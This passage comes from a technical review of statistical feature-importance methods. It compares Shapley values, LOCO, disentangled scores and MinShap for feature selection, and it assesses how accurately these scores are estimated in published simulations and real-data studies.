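1. Map the features $X$ to new features $Z$ that are independent of one another.
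2. Compute the conditional importance of each new feature. Independence means that no other feature can stand in for it.
3. Pass the credit back to the original features, weighting each new feature's score by the square of how strongly the original feature responds to it.

For standardised normal features with correlation matrix $\Sigma$, the map can be $Z = \Sigma^{-1/2}X$, which makes the features independent while changing them as little as possible. The score of an original feature $X_l$ is then

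$$\phi_{X_l} = \sum_j \big(\Sigma^{1/2}\big)_{jl}^2 \, \phi_{Z_j}.$$

The correlated pair shows how this works. The original features are mixtures of the new ones, $X_1 = aZ_1 + bZ_2$ and $X_2 = bZ_1 + aZ_2$, with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$ and $2ab = \rho$. Since $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise, $Z_1$ scores $a^2$ and $Z_2$ scores $b^2$. Passing the credit back gives

$$\phi_{X_1} = a^4 + b^4 = 1 - \tfrac{\rho^2}{2}, \qquad \phi_{X_2} = 2a^2b^2 = \tfrac{\rho^2}{2}.$$

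These are exactly the Shapley values. The two methods agree for any linear model with two standardised normal features, but they can differ with three. For example, if $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise and each pair of the three features has a correlation of 0.5, then $X_1$ has a Shapley value of 0.806 and a disentangled score of 0.796.

For other kinds of data, the result depends on the map. The default is entropic optimal transport, which pairs the original features with independent normal ones so that the distance between them is small, then smooths the pairing. Du and colleagues state that a different map defines a different score, and they advise users to report which map they chose. The scores can differ a lot. For two identical columns that explain a variance of 1, the linear formula gives each column ½, while the map in the paper's example, which sends the shared column to a single new feature,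 gives each column 1.

A more serious problem is that a feature can get a high score without helping to predict the outcome under squared error. This goes beyond Du and colleagues' warning that a high score doesn't mean a feature is indispensable. In another of the paper's examples, the features are a standard normal $U$ and its standardised square, and $Y$ is $U$ plus noise. The square doesn't help predict $Y$, either alone or together with $U$, so it is a dummy and its Shapley value is zero. With the map in this example, the disentangled score is 1 for $U$ and 2 for the square. The square gets more credit because it responds more strongly to changes in $U$, even though opposite values of $U$ give the same square.

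The researchers also compared the methods in simulations similar to Verdinelli and Wasserman's, with 2,000 observations. In the linear model with a correlation of 0.8, the disentangled score, the Shapley value and decorrelated LOCO all gave $X_1$ a score of at least 16, while LOCO and normalised LOCO gave it much lower scores. The normalised LOCO score is probably low because of how they estimated it, since its population value is 25 and they used ordinary random forests.

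In the cosine model, the Shapley value substantially underestimated the importance of both features. This is partly due to estimation error, since population Shapley values sum exactly to the explained variance and the estimates used only 100 samples. The comparison therefore partly tests how well forests can estimate each score, and it doesn't establish which score is right.

### An analysis of HIV-1 resistance

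Du and colleagues applied their method to 611 samples of HIV-1 with 832 features, which biologists had organised into 14 groups. The outcome was whether the virus resisted VRC01, an antibody that can neutralise it. They scored every feature and summed the scores within each group. After correcting for the number of tests, they found 30 of the original features significant, compared with 19 of the disentangled ones.

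The highest-scoring group contained sites that vary together with the antibody's binding footprint, the part of the virus it attaches to. Features of the sugar molecules linked to VRC01 ranked second, and the footprint itself ranked third. Four other groups had smaller but significant scores. Groups describing viral geometry and geographic origin contributed little.

The leading groups are correlated, so LOCO could give some of them low scores. The new method also traces where each group's credit comes from. The top two groups get most of their credit from their own disentangled features. The footprint shares its credit with two other groups, one describing the binding sites for CD4 (a receptor on human cells) and the other describing the exposed surface of the virus.

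Williamson and colleagues also identified the footprint and the sugars as important in an earlier analysis that used another importance measure. Both analyses used the same dataset, so their agreement shows only that the finding doesn't depend on the choice of score, although Du and colleagues call it external validation. The statistical theory behind the significance tests assumes a fixed number of features and a growing sample, but this dataset has more features than samples. Adding up the scores in a group also doesn't measure how much worse a predictor would perform without that group. To measure that, the researchers would have to remove the whole group and refit the model.

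## Can Shapley contributions be used to select features?

Feature selection means finding the smallest set of features that predicts the outcome as well as the full set. A common procedure ranks features by Shapley value, or by mean absolute SHAP value, and keeps those above a cutoff. This can keep a redundant proxy and drop a feature needed for prediction. A Shapley value averages a feature's contributions when added to different sets of other features, which loses information. MinShap uses the smallest contribution instead. It selects the right features under certain assumptions about how the data arose, but it can discard useful features when those assumptions fail.

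### Ranking by the average

Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, give an example with three independent features, $A$, $B$ and $C$. The outcome $Y$ is their sum plus noise. A fourth feature, $D$, is the same sum plus separate noise. $A$, $B$, $C$ and both noise terms have the same variance. The table gives the share of the variance of $Y$ that each set of features explains.

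| Number of features | Without $D$ | With $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.250 | 0.563 |
| Two | 0.500 | 0.583 |
| Three | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| Four | – | 0.750 |

$D$ is redundant, because $A$, $B$ and $C$ together explain as much as all four. But $D$ has a Shapley value of 0.255, and the other three have 0.165 each. An analyst who keeps the three features with the highest Shapley values therefore gets $D$ and two of the others, which explain 0.625, while $A$, $B$ and $C$ explain 0.75.

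Ranking the features by a better score would not fully solve this problem. The best single feature is $D$ and the best pair includes $D$, but the best set of three does not. Anyone who selects from the top of a fixed ranking that puts $D$ first will have $D$ in every larger set.

Recursive elimination deletes the lowest-ranked feature and rescores the rest. Here it deletes $A$, $B$ or $C$ first. If the analyst rejects any deletion that reduces accuracy, the procedure stops immediately and keeps all four features, including the redundant one.

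The ranking can be further off than this. In another of Ma and Tourani's examples, $Y$ depends mostly on whether two binary features match, and a third feature influences both of them. The value function is the accuracy of the best guess of $Y$, which is 50 percent with no features, 82 percent with the third feature alone, and 90 percent with the first two together. The third feature adds nothing once the first two are present, but its Shapley value is 0.22, more than the other two features' combined 0.18.

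Ma and Tourani also prove that the ranking is right in a simpler case. If one feature contains all the information that another has about the outcome, and the reverse is not true, the first has the higher Shapley value. This is why the ranking was correct in the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$. The result does not cover $D$, which only $A$, $B$ and $C$ together can replace.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, argue that the Shapley axioms may work against feature selection. Symmetry is the clearest case. An analyst with two identical columns wants to keep one and delete the other, but symmetry gives both a Shapley value of ½, so any cutoff keeps both or deletes both. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also think the Shapley value is unsuitable for selection, because it gives credit to irrelevant features.

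Another response is to change the weights in the average. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, study single predictions and judge a ranking by how closely the top features alone reproduce the prediction. In one of their examples, the model is $f = 1.5x_1 + x_2$ and the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.6. At the input $(-1, 2)$ the prediction is 0.5. Someone who knew only $x_1$ would expect −2.1, and someone who knew only $x_2$ would expect 3.8, so $x_1$ gives the closer guess. But the observational Shapley values are −2.7 and 3.2, so $x_2$ ranks first.

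Kwon and Zou found that such mistakes affect more inputs when the correlation is higher. They drop the efficiency requirement because multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change the ranking. They also learn from the data how much weight to give a feature's contributions to small and large sets. This can improve the order in which features are added to recover a prediction, but a redundant feature can still have a positive average under the new weights.

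### Taking the smallest contribution

Zheng and Raskutti keep the contributions and replace the average with the minimum:

$$m_j = \min_{S \not\ni j} \big[ V(S \cup \{j\}) - V(S) \big].$$

A feature passes only if it adds something to every set it could join. In the chain, the features' minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so only $X_3$ passes. In Ma and Tourani's first example, $D$ adds nothing once $A$, $B$ and $C$ are present, so it fails. $A$ adds 0.25 when it enters first, 0.021 when only $D$ is present and 0.125 when it enters last. Its minimum contribution is 0.021, so it passes, and so do $B$ and $C$.

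The minimum can never exceed conditional importance, because the contribution in last place is one of those it ranges over. If we knew $V$ exactly, MinShap would therefore never keep a feature that conditional importance rejects. It might still reject a feature that conditional importance keeps. Zheng and Raskutti rule this out with a condition they call null monotonicity: if a feature adds nothing to a set $S$, it also adds nothing to any larger set $T$. In symbols, for $S \subseteq T$ and $j \notin T$,

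$$V(S \cup \{j\}) - V(S) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; V(T \cup \{j\}) - V(T) = 0.$$

The condition allows a feature's contribution to grow as other features are added, unless that contribution starts at zero. The contribution of $A$ rises from 0.021 to 0.125 without violating the condition.

Their theorem states that under null monotonicity, a feature's smallest contribution is zero exactly when the feature is redundant. If the smallest contribution is zero, the feature adds nothing to some set, so by null monotonicity it adds nothing to the set of all the other features, and so it is redundant. Conversely, if a feature adds nothing to the set of all the others, that contribution is zero, which is the minimum because contributions to explained variance are never negative.

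If the minimum and conditional importance give the same answer, the reason to compute the minimum is statistical. LOCO uses a single comparison to assess a feature, which Zheng and Raskutti argue becomes unreliable when features are strongly correlated or interact. MinShap uses many comparisons, and any one of them can show that a feature is redundant.

### The algorithm and its threshold

An estimated minimum is rarely exactly zero, so MinShap needs a threshold. The algorithm has three steps:

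1. Draw $K$ random orderings of the features.
2. Go through each ordering and refit the model as each feature enters. Record how much the error falls and estimate the sampling variance of that fall.
3. Find each feature's smallest contribution and keep the feature if this is at least $t_j = \sqrt{-2\ln(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma_j^2}$.

Here $\alpha$ is the false positive rate the analyst will accept, and $\hat\sigma_j^2$ is the estimated variance of the smallest contribution. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the threshold is about 2.45 standard errors.

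The algorithm doesn't need all $p!$ orderings. Suppose $m$ other features together make feature $j$ redundant. A random ordering puts $j$ after all of them with probability $1/(m+1)$, since each of the $m+1$ features is equally likely to come last. The chance that at least one of $K$ orderings does so is

$$1 - \left(\frac{m}{m+1}\right)^K.$$

For $m = 8$ and 50 orderings, this is 99.7 percent. The number of orderings needed therefore depends on the number of features that matter, not the total number.

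Several of Zheng and Raskutti's experiments use twice as many orderings as there are relevant features, so they use 16 orderings for eight features. The chance that at least one of 16 orderings reveals the redundancy is only 85 percent. Their proof that the false positive rate stays below $\alpha$ leaves out the runs in which no ordering reveals it. In the worst case, the rate could exceed $\alpha$ by about 15 percentage points with 16 orderings, but by only 0.3 points with 50.

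Fifty orderings of 20 features require 1,000 model fits, compared with 21 for LOCO. Zheng and Raskutti suggest running the fits in parallel, or filling in absent features with their averages instead of refitting. Filling in averages measures how much a fixed model relies on each feature, which can differ from the result of refitting.

### The largest p-value

The same contributions can also be used in a standard significance test. For each ordering, the analyst computes a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the true contribution were zero. Max-p keeps a feature if its largest p-value is below $\alpha$.

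Max-p requires every test to succeed, so it doesn't need the usual correction for the chance that one of many tests succeeds by luck. It differs from MinShap mainly in its threshold, which comes from a normal approximation and is 1.96 standard errors at the 5 percent level.

Both rules become stricter as $K$ grows. Zheng and Raskutti's formula for missed features treats the orderings as independent. Under that assumption, a relevant feature that passes each test with probability 0.99 passes all 50 with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. The true figure is probably higher, because all the tests use the same data and tend to succeed or fail together.

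To reduce these losses, Zheng and Raskutti also use partial conjunction tests, which require only that at least $u$ of the $K$ contributions differ from zero. Setting $u = K$ gives Max-p again. The simplest version sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the $u$-th by $K-u+1$ and compares the result with $\alpha$. Two others, named after Fisher and Stouffer, combine the $K-u+1$ largest p-values into one statistic and assume that the p-values are independent. Zheng and Raskutti justify this assumption by drawing the orderings independently, but p-values computed from the same rows can still be dependent.

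Lowering $u$ can also let the test select redundant features, because a redundant feature can have a positive contribution in most orderings. In Ma and Tourani's first example, $D$ adds something in every ordering except the quarter in which it enters last. With enough data, a test that requires 70 percent of the contributions to be positive would select $D$. In several simulations, Zheng and Raskutti search for $u$ between 70 and 100 percent of $K$ and choose the value that gives the most accurate selection. They know which features are relevant in those simulations, but in real data the choice has to rely on prediction error.

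### Features that add nothing at first

In the exclusive-or example, neither coin improves the prediction when it enters first, so each coin's minimum contribution is 0. MinShap therefore discards both coins and loses all the predictive power.

Zheng and Raskutti exclude this case by assuming faithfulness. In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. Under faithfulness, two variables are independent only when the arrows imply it, not because effects cancel exactly. Exclusive-or violates this assumption because each coin has an arrow into $Y$ but is independent of it.

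Faithfulness does not rule out the product example, where $Y$ is $ZW$ plus noise and the two features are independent. Knowing $Z$ changes the spread of $Y$ but not its average, so $Z$ and $Y$ are dependent, as the arrow implies. A feature reduces squared error only if knowing it changes the average of $Y$, so $Z$ and $W$ each add 0 when they enter first, and MinShap discards them too.

The theory requires a loss function that is sensitive to any change in the distribution of $Y$. Zheng and Raskutti give squared error as an example, but the product shows that squared error does not meet this requirement. A logarithmic loss would be sensitive to the change in spread if the analyst modeled the whole distribution and not only the average.

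Identical columns break faithfulness as well, and MinShap discards both, just as one-at-a-time LOCO does.

### Colliders among the features

Zheng and Raskutti derive null monotonicity from faithfulness and a second assumption, that the outcome does not influence any feature. Their proof concerns colliders, which are variables that two others both affect. Learning a collider's value makes those two variables informative about each other. The scale reading from earlier is an example. The weights of the clothes and the person are independent, but once we know the reading, heavier clothes imply a lighter person.

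The proof states that adding a feature $X_k$ can make $X_j$ informative about $Y$ only if both $X_j$ and $Y$ affect $X_k$, which the second assumption forbids. This overlooks colliders among the features themselves:

$$X_j \to X_k \leftarrow X_m \to Y.$$

No arrow leaves $Y$ here, but $X_j$ becomes informative about $Y$ once $X_k$ is present, because $X_j$ then helps predict $X_m$. Null monotonicity therefore fails even though both assumptions hold. The July 2026 revision of the paper still contains this proof.

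Suppose $X_j$ is the weight of the clothes, $X_k$ the scale reading and $X_m$ the person's weight, and $Y$ equals the person's weight plus noise. The clothes add 0 when they enter first, ½ when only the reading is present and 0 once the person's weight is present. Their contribution grows from zero, which violates null monotonicity, but the theorem still gives the right answer, since their minimum contribution is zero and they are redundant.

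The same is true in general if the analyst has recorded every common cause and uses a value function that detects every kind of dependence. If $X_j$ directly affects $Y$, faithfulness implies that no set of other features makes the two independent, so every contribution is positive, as Ma and Tourani prove. If $X_j$ does not directly affect $Y$, the other features include all the direct causes of $Y$. Given those, $X_j$ adds no information about $Y$, so its conditional importance is zero. In both cases the minimum contribution is zero exactly when the feature is redundant, so the theorem's conclusion doesn't need null monotonicity.

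The conclusion fails when a common cause is missing from the data. If nobody records the person's weight, the clothes are the suppressor from earlier, with a smallest contribution of 0 and a conditional importance of ½. MinShap discards them, and the explained variance falls from 1 to ½. This is a serious limitation for observational data, where analysts can rarely be sure that they have measured every common cause.

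It also fails when the outcome affects a feature. In the earlier diabetes example, breakfast size is unrelated to diabetes but helps a doctor interpret the glucose reading. The smallest contribution of breakfast size is zero, so MinShap would discard it and make the diagnosis less accurate. Any model that diagnoses a disease from its symptoms violates the assumption that the outcome doesn't affect the features, although Zheng and Raskutti describe this assumption as standard in machine learning.

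### Simulations

Zheng and Raskutti compared MinShap with LOCO, the lasso and the generalised covariance measure (GCM). GCM predicts the outcome $Y$ from all the features except $X_j$, predicts $X_j$ from the same features, and tests whether the two sets of errors are correlated. A correlation means that $X_j$ and $Y$ are related in a way that the other features don't explain. But GCM can miss a nonlinear relationship. For example, if $Y = X_j^2$ and $X_j$ is symmetric around zero, the errors are uncorrelated even though $X_j$ determines $Y$.

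The main simulations had 20 normally distributed features, 3,000 samples and 100 runs, with 50 orderings for MinShap. The predictor was XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The first of four models mixes linear effects with interactions:

$$Y = 4X_1 + 4X_2 + 3X_3X_4 + 3X_5 + 2X_6 + 2X_5X_6 + X_7 + X_8 + \text{noise}.$$

The table gives the stability of each method, which is the number of features that both runs in a pair select, divided by the number that at least one selects, averaged over all pairs of runs. For the last two columns, Zheng and Raskutti ran LOCO and GCM repeatedly on random halves of the data and kept the features selected at least 80 percent of the time.

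| Model | MinShap | LOCO | GCM | Lasso | LOCO, subsampled | GCM, subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear plus interactions | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nonlinear | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Conditional interactions | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

A stable method can still select the wrong features. The lasso was perfectly stable in two of the nonlinear models but often wrong. MinShap was also more accurate than the three alternatives in their basic form. LOCO selected too many irrelevant features, and GCM missed too many relevant ones.

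With subsampling, LOCO matched MinShap's accuracy in three of the four models and did worse only in the nonlinear one, although it took much longer to run. Much of MinShap's advantage over a single LOCO run therefore seems to come from combining many fits, which an analyst can do without taking a minimum.

In a smaller experiment with neural networks, LOCO selected irrelevant features more than half the time. A calibrated test at the 5 percent level would select them about one time in twenty. This suggests a problem with the fitted models or LOCO's cutoff, rather than with conditional importance itself.

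The simulations also omit the hardest case for MinShap, where two independent features matter only through their product. In the first model, $X_3$ and $X_4$ enter only as a product, but their correlation is 0.5. The average of $3X_3X_4$ given $X_3$ is therefore $1.5X_3^2$, so $X_3$ alone explains a variance of 4.5. If the two were independent, neither would explain any variance alone, and MinShap should discard both. The features that are multiplied together in the conditional interaction model are also correlated.

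Zheng and Raskutti varied the sample size from 100 to 3,000 and found that with small samples, MinShap selected features less accurately than LOCO and GCM because it missed many relevant ones. MinShap also lost accuracy as the share of relevant features increased, whereas LOCO and GCM improved. In both settings, the partial conjunction tests recovered some of the missed features when $u$ was well chosen. These results fit the method, since a feature has to pass every test, and a small sample makes each test harder to pass.

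### Real data

With real data nobody knows which features are relevant, so Zheng and Raskutti compared the prediction error after selection. One dataset covers 20,640 districts in California, with eight features and the median house value as the outcome. The error is the mean squared error, with house values in units of $100,000.

| Predictor | Method | Features kept | Error | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
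| Random forest | MinShap | 3 | 0.346 | 1.00 |
| Random forest | LOCO | 7 | 0.320 | 0.88 |
| Random forest | GCM | 7 | 0.316 | 0.95 |
| XGBoost | MinShap | 4 | 0.328 | 0.92 |
| XGBoost | LOCO | 7 | 0.326 | 0.77 |
| XGBoost | GCM | 7 | 0.326 | 0.84 |

With random forests, MinShap kept only latitude, longitude and median income. Its error was 8 percent higher than LOCO's, a difference more than three times either method's standard error, so at least some of the features it discarded were useful to the forest. With XGBoost, MinShap also kept the average number of people per household, and the difference in error was negligible.

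Zheng and Raskutti emphasise that MinShap consistently selects the most significant features. That is a reasonable goal for someone who wants a short, stable list, but their original goal was to discard only redundant features. In their data on 442 diabetes patients, MinShap kept just two features and had a higher error than GCM, which kept four or six. On the red wine data, MinShap and LOCO most often selected the same features, but MinShap's selection varied less between subsets of the data.

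Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Min-Marginal Power Indices for Multi-Objective Feature Selection*, apply the minimum to a yes-or-no question, whether a set of features is acceptable. A set is acceptable if a model fitted on it achieves at least 95 percent of the full model's performance. They flag a feature as harmful if adding it to some acceptable set makes that set unacceptable. Adding a feature never harms an ideal predictor, so any harm they detect comes from fitting models to limited data. They say the method, unlike MinShap, needs no cutoff for the score, but the analyst still has to choose the 95 percent threshold.

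They tested the method on six datasets and compared it with deleting the same number of features by lowest mean absolute SHAP value, lowest MinShap score or lowest Banzhaf index. The Banzhaf index averages a feature's contributions, giving every set of other features equal weight. They found no significant difference between the methods.

On four of the datasets, Shi and Zhao removed less than one feature on average, so the methods' results could differ little. They removed the most features from Madelon, an average of 44 out of 100. The model scored 0.788 with all features, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.799 after deletion by SHAP, 0.786 after deletion by MinShap and 0.714 after random deletion. This comparison tests only MinShap's ranking, because they fixed the number of deletions instead of using its threshold. Most of Madelon's features are irrelevant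 rather than redundant, so it is also a weak test of how the scores treat proxies.

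## How accurately can these scores be estimated from data?

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the worth of every subset of features, so in practice analysts estimate it from a sample of subsets. Observational Shapley values also require a model of how the features depend on each other, and mistakes in that model move credit between correlated features. In simulations with known answers, most methods found the right features, but their rankings were less reliable.

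### Sampling subsets

Each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. Williamson and Feng analysed 4,000 records of intensive-care stays with 37 features, which have about 137 billion subsets. The exact calculation requires fitting a model for each subset, which would take more than 4,000 years at one fit per second. SHAP fills in absent features instead of refitting the model, but *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that exact SHAP values are still intractable for general models, including neural networks.

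The simplest remedy is to draw random orderings and average each feature's contributions over them. The error depends on how much the contributions vary. If the features are independent and their effects are additive, a feature contributes the same amount in every ordering, so one ordering is enough. But each of two identical columns contributes 1 in half the orderings and 0 in the other half, so with $K$ random orderings the estimate has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.05 with 100 orderings. Redundancy can therefore make Shapley values harder to estimate by sampling. Conditional importance doesn't have this source of error, because it always compares the same two sets of features.

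The Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted regression, in which each subset is a data point and its worth is the outcome:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{S} \binom{p-2}{s-1}^{-1} \Big[ V(S) - \sum_{j \in S} \phi_j \Big]^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{p} \phi_j = V(\text{all features}).$$

The first sum covers every subset except the empty and full ones, and $s$ is the size of $S$. For two identical columns, each column alone is worth 1, so without the constraint the regression would give both a score of 1. The constraint makes the scores sum to 1, and the best fit is then ½ each. An analyst can draw $m$ subsets with probabilities proportional to the weights and solve the regression on those alone. Kernel SHAP does this for single predictions, and Williamson and Feng do it for population importance.

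Their main theorem concerns how many subsets to draw. With $n$ observations and $m$ sampled subsets, the variance of an estimated Shapley value is approximately

$$\frac{A}{n} + \frac{B}{m},$$

where $A$ reflects the limited data and $B$ the limited number of subsets. If $m$ stays fixed, the second term remains however much data the analyst collects. The number of sampled subsets therefore has to grow in proportion to the sample size. Growing it faster brings little benefit, because the first term remains. The theorem also requires the fitted submodels to approach the ideal predictors quickly enough, which boosted trees don't necessarily do.

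Williamson and Feng tested the method on simulated data with 200 features, using boosted trees and twice as many subsets as observations. Three features affected the outcome, and four others were proxies correlated with them. As the sample grew from 500 to 4,000, the coverage of the 95 percent confidence intervals rose to the intended level. But the tests often missed the proxies, especially in small samples. The strongest proxy had a Shapley value of only 0.04 on the $R^2$ scale, although it had a correlation of 0.7 with a feature whose value was 0.19.

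In the intensive-care data, they fitted models for only 119 distinct subsets, which took two hours, and the confidence intervals were wide. They explain that the same subsets come up repeatedly because the sampling favours very small and very large ones, but this doesn't seem to account for such a low number. With the weights above, about a quarter of the draws fall on the 74 subsets that contain one feature or all but one, but most of the others are distinct, so drawing 4,000 subsets should produce about 3,000 distinct ones. They seem to have used far fewer draws than the theory recommends, or to have drawn the subsets with different probabilities.

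The feature rankings from boosted trees and neural networks had a rank correlation of 0.71 under this method and 0.37 under mean absolute SHAP values. Williamson and Feng conclude that SHAP values are a poor substitute for population importance. However, the lower agreement under SHAP isn't necessarily an estimation error, since two models can predict equally well while relying on different features from a correlated group.

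### A shortcut for decision trees

On the same data, Kernel SHAP took about 20 hours, while Tree SHAP finished in a few minutes. Lundberg and colleagues designed Tree SHAP for models built from decision trees. Its path-dependent version needs no separate model of the features. It sends the input down the tree, and where the tree splits on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it.

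The result depends on the tree's structure as well as its predictions. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree in 95 percent of rows. Tree A splits only on $x_1$ and predicts its value. Tree B splits on $x_2$ first, then on $x_1$ in both branches, and makes the same predictions. The table shows the path-dependent calculation when both features are 1.

| Features present | Tree A | Tree B |
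|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.275 and 0.225 |

The two trees compute the same function, but $x_2$ gets no credit in tree A and almost half in tree B. The scores for tree A equal the interventional Shapley values, and those for tree B equal the observational ones. A random forest can contain both kinds of tree because it considers a random selection of features at each split. Its path-dependent scores can then fall anywhere between the interventional and observational values, so they are hard to interpret when features are correlated.

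### Errors in modelling dependence

For the earlier model $f(x) = x_1$ at the input $(1, 1)$, with a correlation of 0.9 between $x_1$ and the ignored feature $x_2$, the correct observational scores are 0.55 and 0.45. An analyst who estimates the correlation as 0.6 gets 0.7 and 0.3. Both pairs sum to 1, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the mistake.

The same thing happens with more features. If the estimated value of a set with $s$ of the $p$ features is too high by $\delta$, the scores of its members rise by a combined $\delta/\binom{p}{s}$, and the scores of the other features fall by the same total.

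*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compared six types of estimator. The times below are for explaining 250 predictions of a model with eight features.

| Estimator | How it finds the value of a set | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Fills in absent features from random rows | 36 minutes |
| Empirical | Fills them in from rows similar to the input | 9 minutes |
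| Parametric | Assumes a distribution, such as the normal, and samples from it | 37–41 minutes |
| Generative | Learns the distribution with a flexible model and samples from it | 14–39 minutes |
| Separate regression | Fits one regression per subset to predict the model's output | Under 1 second to 59 minutes |
| Surrogate regression | Fits a single regression for all subsets | 3 seconds to 14 hours |

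In the simulations, the features followed a normal distribution, so the researchers could compute the true scores. They raised the correlation between neighbouring features from 0 to 0.9. The independence estimator was accurate at a correlation of 0 but often the least accurate at high correlations. Its results at high correlations are errors only if the goal is to estimate the observational score, because the estimator computes the interventional score.

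Parametric estimators were usually the most accurate, but they had the advantage of assuming the right distribution. When the researchers generated skewed, heavy-tailed features, the estimator that assumed a normal distribution did worse. They found that generative estimators were the best option for an unknown distribution when correlations were low or moderate. Separate regressions improved relative to the others as the correlation rose, probably because a few features are then enough to predict most of the model's output.

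Nobody knows the true scores for real data, so Olsen and colleagues measured how closely the estimated value of each set of features matched the model's actual predictions. One dataset contained seven size and weight measurements of abalone (a shellfish), with an average correlation of 0.89. On this dataset, the squared error was 8.67 for the independence estimator and 1.17 for the best ones. Even a perfect estimator would have some error on this measure, so the measure can rank estimators but can't show how close their estimates are to the true values. Errors for different sets could also cancel out when they are combined into Shapley values.

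*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) extended the comparison to TabPFN, a neural network trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN makes predictions on a new table without further training, so it can act as a separate regression for every subset of features. In the hardest of the earlier simulations, it was more accurate than the generative estimators at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9. Parametric estimators were still better on normally distributed data, but they deteriorated notably when the distribution changed. When the model being explained wasn't smooth, TabPFN was slightly less accurate than tree-based regressions but much faster. It speeds up the work for each subset but doesn't reduce how many there are, and the researchers limited the study to datasets small enough to evaluate every subset.

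### Recovering known importance scores

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested how well estimates recover four population targets: stand-alone importance, conditional importance, the Shapley value, and structural importance, which is a yes-or-no score for whether the ideal predictor needs the feature. They estimated stand-alone importance by fitting a model on one feature and conditional importance by LOCO. For Shapley values they used SAGE, which keeps the full model fixed, averages its predictions over the absent features given the present ones, and divides the resulting reduction in error among the features. For structural importance, they checked whether each estimator gave its highest scores to the features the ideal predictor needs.

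They applied these estimators to six predictors: two foundation models (TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2), three versions of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and the elastic net, a penalised linear regression. The data had 10 or 50 normally distributed features, 200 or 1,000 observations, and correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within certain pairs of features. The outcome depended on the average of the two features in some pairs and on only one feature in others, where the second was a proxy. Sixty percent of the features were noise. With four types of outcome, this made 48 scenarios, each repeated 50 times.

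The correct scores change with the correlation. The table below uses the study's formulas to give the population scores for a linear outcome at correlations from 0 to 0.9.

| Feature | Stand-alone importance | Conditional importance | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member of an averaged pair | 0.25 → 0.90 | 0.25 → 0.05 | 0.25 → 0.48 |
| Feature with a proxy | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0.19 | 1 → 0.60 |
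| Proxy | 0 → 0.81 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.41 |

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen measured recovery in three ways. Support is the share of the truly important features that are among those with the highest estimated scores, when the analyst knows how many to select. Rank is the correlation between the estimated and true orderings, excluding noise features. Magnitude is the typical error after rescaling the scores so their absolute values sum to 1. In each cell below, the first number is for TabPFN-3 and the range covers the three boosted-tree methods.

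| Target and outcome | Support | Rank | Magnitude error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, linear | 0.99; 0.88–0.93 | 0.83; 0.71–0.78 | 0.008; 0.034–0.076 |
| Stand-alone, nonlinear | 0.94; 0.77–0.85 | 0.92; 0.81–0.87 | 0.014; 0.053–0.098 |
| Conditional, linear | 0.98; 0.94–0.95 | 0.92; 0.88–0.90 | 0.011; 0.022–0.025 |
| Conditional, nonlinear | 0.90; 0.90–0.91 | 0.81; 0.74–0.78 | 0.020; 0.027–0.031 |
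| Conditional, interactions only | 0.82; 0.79–0.83 | 0.73; 0.65–0.71 | 0.027; 0.044–0.058 |
| Shapley, linear | 0.97; 0.97–0.98 | 0.73; 0.72–0.74 | 0.045; 0.044–0.047 |
| Shapley, nonlinear | 0.91; 0.90–0.91 | 0.80; 0.79–0.82 | 0.055; 0.057–0.061 |
| Shapley, interactions only | 0.96; 0.89–0.95 | 0.74; 0.59–0.70 | 0.057; 0.059–0.084 |

TabICLv2 performed much like TabPFN-3. The elastic net did well on linear outcomes but found only 37 percent of the conditionally important features when the outcome consisted of interactions. With interactions only, there is no stand-alone ranking to recover because every stand-alone importance is zero. Results for a fourth type of outcome, with threshold effects, were close to those for linear outcomes.

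For structural importance, LOCO had a support of 0.94 to 0.99 on linear and threshold outcomes with the foundation models and boosted trees, but only 0.79 to 0.83 on outcomes with interactions.

The foundation models' clearest advantage was in estimating stand-alone importance, but part of that advantage may come from how the researchers tuned the boosted trees. They chose the trees' settings using all the features, then reused those settings for single-feature models, which can cause overfitting.

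These figures are averages over the three correlations. The study reports results for each correlation mainly as differences between the foundation models and the boosted trees, which show little about how much recovery worsens as correlation rises. One exception is a scenario with interactions, 50 features, 1,000 observations and a correlation of 0.9, where support for conditional importance was 0.67 with TabPFN-3, 0.57 with TabICLv2 and 0.75 on average with boosted trees. This scenario is hard because, at this correlation, each member of an averaged pair uniquely explains only about 1 percent of the total explainable variance.

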